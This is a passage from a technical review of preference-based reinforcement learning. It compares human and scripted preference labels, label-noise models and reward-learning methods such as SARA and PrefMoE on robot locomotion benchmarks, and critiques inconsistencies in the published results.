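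### Agreement among the participants

To measure how far the participants agreed with each other, Metcalf and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the chance that two participants give the same answer about a pair, and $\bar P_e$ is the chance that they would do so by luck. If people used the four options equally often, $\bar P_e$ would be 25%. Two people would then have agreed 32.5% of the time in the first round, when kappa was about 0.1, and 59% of the time in the last round, when it was 0.45.

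A second measure scores each pair from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. In the first round, most pairs scored below 0.4, which the paper calls a weak preference. But with two options, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a vote of about 80% to 20%, so some of these pairs could still have had clear majorities.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of the later rounds. One of its main findings is that labelling becomes harder as the robot approaches the target behaviour, but elsewhere it suggests that labelling becomes easier, because agreement rises and ties become slightly rarer. Its descriptions of ties for walk and run also conflict. One passage describes a steady fall up to the last round, and another describes a rise after step 110,000.

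The difficulty of judging the clips is a poor explanation for the stand result in particular. By the eighth round, participants agreed strongly on most stand pairs, and ties had become rarer. If difficulty were the cause, they should have disagreed with each other or called more ties. They may instead have shared a standard that differs from the task reward. In that case, the score of 0.61 doesn't show whether the robot stood badly or just differently from what the task reward favours.

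A good score doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour either. Metcalf and colleagues point out that the "walk" learned from human labels is really a run, because both feet leave the ground at once.

### What a 50-person majority removes

If each participant independently has a 70% chance of choosing the clip that most people would prefer, a majority vote of 50 participants is right 99.8% of the time. With a 60% chance per person, the majority is still right about 90% of the time. *Candidate Labeling for Crowd Learning* (2018) describes this as a well-known property of voting that holds under mild conditions on how reliable the labellers are.

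The study therefore tests shared human judgement rather than the noisy single labels that most projects can afford. Some random error probably remains in the first round, where answers were so divided that another 50 people might have picked a different winner. But random individual mistakes can't easily explain why a quarter or more of the majority labels differed from the scripted ones.

Majority voting doesn't remove an error that most people share, such as overlooking the same small stumble. It also hides minority preferences. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) considers groups whose answers consistently differ from the majority's because they want something else. If 40% of participants prefer a slow, careful gait, majority voting counts their answers as errors.

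Single labels may also be harder to learn from. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), none of the tested methods predicted the *Uni-RLHF* labels well. The paper suggests that labels from many people may follow conflicting standards.

### Different pairs after the first round

After the first round, each policy learned from its own labels and moved differently, so the next round's pairs also differed. A small early difference could grow over nine more rounds. The gap after step 190,000 therefore reflects both the labels and the differences in the behaviour that people and the scripted teacher judged.

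Labelling also stopped at step 190,000, and training continued for another 310,000 steps with the reward model frozen. During those steps the policy could reach movements unlike any in the labelled clips, and the learned reward may be wrong for them. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the rewards learned from people generalized less well to these new movements. That is plausible, but poor generalization wouldn't show that people had labelled the late clips badly.

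Metcalf and colleagues could have run a better test. They already had scripted labels for the pairs that people judged in every round, because they had used them to calculate label agreement. Training one reward model on the late-round human labels and another on the scripted labels for the same pairs, as they did for the first round, would have shown how much of the gap comes from the labels themselves.

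### Close pairs are hard to judge and hard to replace

The method of choosing pairs may have made the late rounds harder than necessary. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) argue in *S-EPOA* that choosing pairs by disagreement favours clips with similar returns, because the Bradley–Terry probability changes fastest when the two returns are equal. If one reward model estimates the difference in return between two clips as −1 and another as 1, their predictions are 27% and 73%. If the estimates are 3 and 5, the predictions are 95% and 99%. The estimates differ by 2 in both cases, but the predictions differ much more when the clips have similar estimated returns.

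When Mu, Luan and colleagues labelled clips themselves, their labels agreed with the task reward less often as the difference in return between the clips shrank. *DAPPER* (2025) reports that people couldn't distinguish about 60% of the most similar pairs, although they were over 80% accurate when they did choose.

The same difficulty appears with offline data. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) labelled recordings of the two-legged walker and skipped pairs they couldn't judge. When they chose pairs by disagreement, they could judge 53% of them, and those labels matched the task reward 67% of the time. A method that selects clearer pairs raised these figures to 63% and 87%, and the trained policy's return rose from 266 to 421. The recordings came from early in training, so clips that are far from expert behaviour can still be hard to compare if they are similar to each other.

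Keeping only the clearest pairs can also backfire. Metcalf and colleagues compared training on the 100 first-round pairs that participants agreed on most, the 100 they agreed on least, and a random 100.

| First-round pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The high-agreement pairs did worse than random ones on stand and walk, and about equally well on run. Only about 30 pairs per task had even moderate agreement, so the "highest" group still contained many unclear votes. The test also provides little evidence about filtering late-round labels, on which people agreed more.

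Bakshi and Bose's experiment suggests why close pairs are useful. They labelled 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a drawer and couldn't decide on 55. Their labels matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. The robot then planned with the learned reward, sampling many sequences of actions and favouring those with the highest predicted reward. When it searched hard for high rewards, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the imitation policy the search started from opened it every time.

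The researchers then replaced their labels with the true order. The robot succeeded in 6 of 10 runs with all 300 pairs, and in 6 of 10 again when they dropped 55 at random. It never succeeded with only the pairs they had been able to decide, even though every label was now correct, because the order of the close pairs was missing.

This planner exploits errors in the reward more aggressively than IQL does, so those errors may harm offline policies less. The result also doesn't hold for every task. When the arm had to slide a plate, human labels gave a return of 1,066, compared with 499 for labels from a deliberately noisy scripted teacher.

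### Do the results justify scripted labels?

Metcalf and colleagues write that their results "justify the use of synthetic labellers" for developing methods and testing their components. They also warn that conclusions based on scripted labels may not hold for people, because the policies diverged after the last round. They try to reconcile the two claims by saying conclusions are likely to generalize up to that round.

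For most of the labelling period, scripted labels predicted how well this method would learn from the majority vote of 50 people. That makes them useful for finding bugs or checking that a method learns at all. But researchers usually compare methods by their final performance, which scripted labels overestimated.

The study also can't show whether scripted labels rank methods correctly, because it tested only one method. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues introduced that method in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. It also trains the reward model to represent how the robot's state changes. A study would at minimum need to test two methods with both scripted and human labels to justify using scripted labels to choose between them.

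### Datasets with many near-expert segments

The late-stage results suggest that scripted labels overstate what people could teach a reward model from near-expert recordings. This is an inference, since Metcalf and colleagues didn't test a fixed dataset. When two expert clips differ only slightly in speed, people may call a tie or judge by something other than speed. Scripted labels would then give the reward model fine distinctions that human labels lack.

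The effect should depend on the mix of behaviour in the dataset. In a medium-expert dataset that is half expert, about a quarter of random pairs contain two expert segments, and about half contain one expert segment and one weaker one. These mixed pairs should be easier to judge, and they may be enough for a high score. A purely expert dataset has no mixed pairs, but plain imitation already does well there. A dataset of good but improvable behaviour would be a better test, because improving the policy would require distinguishing between segments of similar quality.

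The scores in *Uni-RLHF* give mixed support. On its six datasets with expert behaviour, switching from scripted to crowdsourced labels lowered the average IQL score by 10.6 points with the MR but by only 0.7 with the transformer. More than half of the MR's drop comes from what was probably a failed run on hammer-expert.

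## Random label errors and annotators who disagree

In *Uni-RLHF*, each label is one person's answer, with no majority vote to remove mistakes. Some labels are mistakes, and others are sincere judgements from annotators with a different idea of good movement. Robustness experiments mostly simulate the mistakes, by reversing labels at random.

### B-Pref's imperfect teachers

Lee and colleagues wrote one program that produces all of their faulty scripted teachers. Given two segments of $H$ steps, it does the following:

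1. If both segments' total task rewards are below a threshold $\delta_\text{skip}$, skip the pair.
2. If the totals differ by less than $\delta_\text{equal}$, call a tie.
3. Otherwise, choose $\sigma^1$ with the probability given below.
4. Reverse that choice with probability $\epsilon$.

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0;\beta,\gamma) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^1\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^1\right)+\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^0\right)}$$

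The perfect teacher has an infinite $\beta$, $\gamma = 1$ and zeros for everything else. Each faulty teacher changes one setting.

| Fault | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $\beta = 1$ | Often picks the worse segment when the totals are close |
| Short-sightedness | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |
| Skipping | $\delta_\text{skip} > 0$ | Gives no answer when both segments are poor |
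| Ties | $\delta_\text{equal} > 0$ | Calls nearly equal segments equal |
| Mistakes | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Reverses one answer in ten |

With $\beta = 1$, the teacher picks the worse segment 27% of the time when the segments' total rewards differ by 1, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistake-prone teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. For the short-sighted teacher, the step ten before the last has about a third of the last step's weight, and the last 22 steps have 90% of the total weight.

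Lee and colleagues tested these teachers only in online learning, where two standard algorithms often did badly when the teachers chose randomly or made mistakes. Skipping and ties were less harmful, and on a four-legged walking task they led to better policies than perfect labels did.

All of these teachers label clips using the task reward, though imperfectly. No setting makes them favor a natural gait or penalize a robot that is about to fall when the clip ends.

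### Flipped labels and different criteria

If $P$ is the chance that a teacher prefers $\sigma^1$, independent flips at rate $\epsilon$ change it to

$$P_\text{flipped} = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)P$$

For any flip rate below 50%, this is above one half whenever $P$ is. The more common answer therefore stays the same for every kind of pair, and collecting more labels helps. Matching the accuracy of clean labels takes roughly $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many noisy labels, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

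Two annotators who use different criteria cause another kind of problem. Suppose Ana values speed and Ben values stability, and they divide 100 pairs of walking clips between them at random. In 80 pairs the faster robot is also steadier, and in the other 20 it is less steady. Ben labels 70% of each group, so he labels 14 of the 20 pairs on which he and Ana disagree, and 14% of all the labels are wrong by her standard. The table compares this with flipping 14% of Ana's own labels at random.

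| Share of labels that favour the faster robot | Random flips | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Faster robot is also steadier (80 pairs) | 86% | 100% |
| Faster robot wobbles (20 pairs) | 86% | 30% |
| All 100 pairs | 86% | 86% |

The labels agree with Ana 86% of the time in both cases. More labels would train the reward model to value speed if the disagreements are random flips, but would strengthen its preference for the steady robot if they come from Ben, even though neither annotator made a mistake. In the second case, a filter that removes labels to which the model assigns low probability would tend to remove Ana's.

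The human labels for the Adroit pen tasks may be an extreme case. Yang and colleagues found that the labels contradict the task reward on 60% of pairs for pen-human and 55% for pen-cloned. If each label were flipped at random with a probability below 50%, such figures would arise only by chance. If these are Kim and colleagues' sets of 100 pairs, 60% is two standard errors above one half, so the labels might be unrelated to the task reward or slightly negatively correlated with it.

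Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise. They added random errors to labels for four-legged robots. As the error rate neared 50%, every method got worse and their method's lead over DPPO shrank. They conclude that label quality is the main limit on their Adroit scores. But random errors in the four-legged robot labels can't show whether the annotators of the pen task were careless or followed other criteria.

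### SARA on flipped author labels

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* introduces SARA, which puts every preferred clip in one set and every rejected clip in another, regardless of how the clips were paired. Tied clips go in both sets. One transformer turns each clip into a vector, and a second turns a random half of a set into a single vector. Training pulls the vectors for two halves of the same set together and pushes vectors from different sets apart. The random split changes every epoch, so the network can't memorize particular groupings.

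After training, the second transformer summarizes the whole preferred set in a vector $z_p^*$. The reward at step $t$ is the similarity between that vector and the vector $z_t$ for the behaviour so far:

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*)$$

Each wrong label in a Bradley–Terry fit directly pushes the reward the wrong way, whereas a misplaced clip in SARA is only one of a hundred or more in the summary. SARA has to tolerate misplaced clips even when all labels are correct. For example, in a half-expert dataset, about a quarter of the expert clips land in the rejected set because they were paired with a slightly better expert clip.

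The experiments flip 10%, 20% or 40% of the non-neutral labels in Kim and colleagues' sets for Hopper and Walker2d, and in the author labels made for DPPO's Kitchen tests. One baseline adds adaptive denoising (ADT) to the Preference Transformer. At each training step, ADT drops up to 30% of the labels, choosing those that fit worst. The table gives average normalized scores over six datasets, with eight seeds each. IQL trained with the task reward averages 76.2.

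| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer with ADT | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

SARA is not clearly better than the Preference Transformer at flip rates up to 10%. Each scores higher on three of the six datasets, both with the original labels and with 10% flipped. At 20% and 40%, SARA scores higher in 10 of 12 comparisons. The paper reports a significant advantage for SARA across all 24 comparisons ($p < 0.01$), but they reuse the same six datasets and label sets at four flip rates, so they aren't independent tests.

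Denoising follows a similar pattern. It lowered the transformer's average at label error rates of 0% and 10% and raised it at 20% and 40%, so a researcher who tested only on the original labels would have rejected it.

The Hopper datasets account for about 80% of SARA's lead with 20% of labels flipped, and scores on them change erratically as more labels are flipped. On hopper-medium-replay, the Preference Transformer scored 74.5 with no flips, 86.3 with 10%, 49.8 with 20% and 58.7 with 40%. On hopper-medium-expert, DPPO fell from 108.1 with no flips to 28.9 with 20%, then rose to 55.1 with 40%. More wrong labels shouldn't help, so much of this variation is probably chance, either in training or in which labels were flipped. If all eight seeds used the same flipped labels, the published standard deviations don't include variation from the choice of labels. On the other five datasets, DPPO's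 average fell only from 61.8 to 60.6 with 20% flipped.

The paper also measures how well the learned rewards correlate with the task reward. With unflipped labels on hopper-medium-expert, the Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.09, yet its policy scored 89.6. With 40% of the labels flipped on hopper-medium-replay, SARA's correlation was 0.02 and its policy scored 65.8. A stable Hopper score is therefore weak evidence that the reward model stayed accurate despite the flipped labels. The clearest evidence for SARA comes from walker2d-medium-replay, where its correlation was 0.56 with 20% of labels flipped, compared with 0.19 for the Preference Transformer.

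All scores come from the best point on the average learning curve, so they can hide the damage if a policy gets worse later in training.

The flip rates are based partly on a 25% disagreement rate between labellers in research on language models. If two people make independent errors at the same rate $\epsilon$, they disagree on $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ of pairs, so a disagreement rate of 25% implies an error rate of about 15%. By that measure, the 20% condition is realistic but the 40% condition is severe, especially because the flips are added to any errors already in the human labels. The tests also don't include annotators who use different criteria. The paper suggests giving SARA separate sets for, say, "preferred and fast" and "preferred and slow", but says testing this would require new datasets.

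### PrefMoE's four reward experts

*PrefMoE* (May 2026) aims to handle annotators who disagree. It builds on PrefMMT, a reward model by Zhao and colleagues that processes states and actions as two separate sequences before combining them. With 100 of Kim and colleagues' labels per task, PrefMMT averaged 88.3 on Hopper and Walker2d, against 83.0 for the Preference Transformer.

PrefMoE replaces PrefMMT's combining stage with four parallel versions, called experts, each of which produces its own rewards. A small network called the router looks at the whole clip and gives the experts weights $g_k$ that add up to 1. The final reward is the weighted average:

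$$\hat r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r_t^k$$

A penalty keeps the router from sending everything to one expert. With a single expert, the model is the same as PrefMMT, so PrefMMT is a well-matched baseline.

Ziqin Yuan and colleagues, who developed PrefMoE, argue that different experts can learn different annotators' criteria. But the router's only input is the clip. The experts can learn that stability matters more in some clips and speed in others, but they can't represent two people's different opinions of the same clip. If Ana and Ben label the same kind of pair, the model still has to give each clip one score, and at best it can predict the 70–30 split between their answers. A single reward model with enough capacity could do that too. Any gain may therefore come more from the larger model, or from averaging several reward estimates, than from separating annotators.

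The noise-filtering baseline, RIME-offline, adapts RIME, an online learning method. It trains three small networks that score each step on its own, without using earlier steps. If a label has less than about a 0.1% chance of being right according to these networks, training temporarily reverses it. Training also leaves out other labels that look unreliable under a second test.

The locomotion and AntMaze experiments use the crowdsourced labels from *Uni-RLHF*, IQL and five seeds.

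| Dataset | Markovian reward model (MR) | RIME-offline | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 69.9 | 70.1 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 35.0 | 42.4 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 96.4 | 96.5 | 107.2 | 108.4 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 68.3 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 79.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 67.0 | 77.3 | 81.4 | 87.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 27.5 | 44.8 | 78.6 | 85.8 |
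| Locomotion average | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| AntMaze average (two mazes) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |

PrefMoE's published locomotion average is 84.3, but its six scores average 83.5. The corrected average reduces its gain over PrefMMT from 6.9 points to 6.1. The smaller gain is still about six standard errors, so variation between seeds doesn't explain it. On five Meta-World tasks, the gain is only 1.2 percentage points.

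Several explanations in Yuan and colleagues' paper don't match its results. They say that PrefMMT narrowly beats PrefMoE on the medium maze because annotators agree more on a simple layout, but in the results table PrefMoE leads by 65.1 to 60.4. They also say that RIME-offline's filter lowers performance on most of the expert datasets, but in the table RIME-offline matches or beats MR there. They repeatedly attribute results to how much annotators disagreed on a task, but don't report a measurement of that disagreement. The annotators for *Uni-RLHF* also followed shared criteria and passed a filter, which should have removed some of the disagreement that PrefMoE is designed to handle.

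### Added flips reverse the order of two methods

Yuan and colleagues then flipped a further 10%, 20% or 30% of the non-tied locomotion labels. PrefMMT lost about 6.8 points on average for each additional 10% of labels flipped, while PrefMoE lost 3.4 and RIME-offline 2.5. PrefMMT started 10 points ahead of RIME-offline, but with 30% flipped it scored 57.0 and RIME-offline scored 59.8.

The paper reports that RIME-offline overtakes PrefMMT at 20% label noise. Based on their average losses, PrefMMT would still lead by 1.5 points at 20%, and RIME-offline would overtake it nearer 24%. PrefMMT must therefore have lost more than its average over the first two steps, or RIME-offline must have lost less. Which method is better depends on the noise in the labels, so testing with only the original labels would lead to the wrong choice for very noisy data.

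Unlike PrefMMT, RIME-offline has a filter and no memory, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of filtering. Comparing PrefMMT with and without the same filter would isolate it. The denoising results for the Preference Transformer come closer to that test, and they also show a benefit from filtering only at higher flip rates.

PrefMoE kept 88% of its score with 30% of the labels flipped. The number of labels may partly explain this. By the rough guide above, 2,000 labels with 30% flipped are equivalent to about 320 clean ones, and Pang and colleagues got good results with far fewer. Their diffusion-based reward averaged 78.8 on nine locomotion datasets with 2,000 crowdsourced pairs, 76.9 with 50 pairs and 64.8 with two. On these datasets, many labels can be wrong before the policy gets much worse.

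### From 10 to 100 annotators

In another test, Yuan and colleagues trained on labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators while keeping the total number of pairs constant. They plot the results but don't give the scores. PrefMoE stayed almost level as the number of annotators grew, PrefMMT dropped the most, and MR and RIME-offline also declined. The two transformers, PrefMoE and PrefMMT, were nearly tied with 10 annotators, but PrefMoE was clearly ahead with 100.

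If the groups were formed as described, this is the most direct evidence that disagreement between people hurts a single reward model more than it hurts PrefMoE. But choosing labels by annotator requires knowing who gave each one, and the comparisons in *Uni-RLHF* don't identify the annotator. The PrefMoE paper doesn't explain how the annotators were identified.

The constant number of pairs is also puzzling. If 100 people had shared the work on a 2,000-pair dataset equally, any 10 of them would have labelled about 200 pairs. Keeping the number constant would then limit every condition to about 200 pairs, but the main results use 2,000. If a few people labelled most of a dataset, its labels don't represent 100 annotators. Publishing the annotator assignments would resolve both questions. Having several people label the same pairs would be a stronger test of whether larger groups disagree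 more.

### The MR's scores in three papers

PrefMoE beats MR by 22.8 points on locomotion, a much larger lead than it has over PrefMMT. But two other groups got much higher MR scores using IQL and nominally the same crowdsourced labels.

| Dataset | MR, Yuan and colleagues | MR, *Uni-RLHF* | MR, Pang and colleagues | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 69.9 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 83.7 |
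| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 35.0 | 38.0 | 36.9 | 56.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 96.4 | 109.4 | 109.0 | 108.4 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 68.3 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 79.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 67.0 | 94.3 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 27.5 | 87.1 | 91.7 | 85.8 |
| Average | 60.7 | 81.2 | 80.1 | 83.5 |

Against these scores, PrefMoE's lead shrinks to 2.3 or 3.4 points. It beats the MR in *Uni-RLHF* on only two of the six datasets, and without halfcheetah-medium-replay it would be slightly behind on average. PrefMMT's 77.4 is below both of the higher MR averages. Pang and colleagues' diffusion-based reward, trained on just two labelled pairs, averaged 65.5 on these datasets, higher than Yuan and colleagues' MR with the full set of labels.

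The AntMaze results differ even more. On the same two mazes, the MR averages 61.1 in *Uni-RLHF*, compared with 25.6 for Yuan and colleagues' MR and 55.0 for PrefMoE. In the large maze alone, the *Uni-RLHF* MR scored 49.9, Yuan and colleagues' MR 6.4 and PrefMoE 44.8. The *Uni-RLHF* MR has no memory, so its score conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' argument that a model without memory can't do well in the large maze however clean the labels are.

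PrefMoE's 22.8-point gain over the MR probably comes largely from a weak baseline. The first MR trained on Kim and colleagues' labels was also weak until Hejna and Sadigh retuned it. The 6.1-point gain over PrefMMT is more credible because both models went through the same setup. PrefMoE may still be better than the MR, since it might also score higher in the setup that produced the better MR results.

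An older result suggests that the training setup is the cause. Zhao and colleagues, whose team overlaps with PrefMoE's, got an MR score of 29.7 on hopper-medium-replay with Kim and colleagues' labels, close to the 27.5 here with labels from different people. In the same experiments, IQL with the task reward scored 58.3 on that dataset, compared with 97.4 in *Uni-RLHF*, and neither of those scores involved preference labels.

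Several differences could be responsible, and the papers don't control for them:

- **The level of the learned rewards.** Negative rewards can ruin Hopper policies, so the range of the MR's outputs and the later rescaling both need checking.
- **The size and training of the reward model.** The higher-scoring MR in *Uni-RLHF* averages three networks. Yuan and colleagues hold back 10% of the labels and keep the version that predicts them best, which may choose a different stopping point.
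- **The IQL code and its settings**, including how it handles falls and time limits.
- **The exact labels**, including ties, skipped pairs and the version of the release.
- **Scoring.** The experiments use three seeds in one case and five in the others, and they may take scores from different points in training.

The easiest first check is to run IQL with the task reward in PrefMoE's setup. If its score falls far below 97 on hopper-medium-replay, the problem is in the offline learning. If it doesn't, using the reward model from *Uni-RLHF* in that setup would show whether the problem is in the reward fit.

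*Uni-RLHF* reported an odd result for the transformer on hopper-medium-replay, a score of only 22.7. When Pang and colleagues trained a transformer reward model on the crowdsourced labels, it scored 88.8. The labels were evidently good enough for a transformer to learn from, and something in the first implementation seems to have failed.

### Reward-model-free methods on crowdsourced labels

A non-exhaustive search found no tests of a reward-model-free method on the *Uni-RLHF* labels, with or without added flips. Pang and colleagues list DPPO and IPL next to their own method in one comparison, but the DPPO and IPL scores match the ones published for author labels.

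The closest evidence on random errors is DPPO's results in the SARA experiments. With 20% of the labels flipped, DPPO failed badly on one dataset, but its results changed little on the other five. DPPO rounds predicted preferences, which could make it sensitive to noise, but the experiments don't test that step separately.

Zhao and colleagues tested CPL on 100 human labels per task without adding errors. With Kim and colleagues' labels, CPL averaged 71.9 on Hopper and Walker2d, slightly above the MR's 69.5, and 28.1 on AntMaze, against 17.3 for the MR. On four Meta-World tasks, its success rate was 37.6%, against 63.3% for the MR. Zhao and colleagues had removed CPL's pretraining phase so that every method would learn from preferences alone, which may account for much of the Meta-World gap. They write that they collected the Meta-World labels themselves, while Yuan and colleagues say the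 labels came from ten annotators. If so, the Meta-World experiment comes closest to testing a reward-model-free method on labels from a group.
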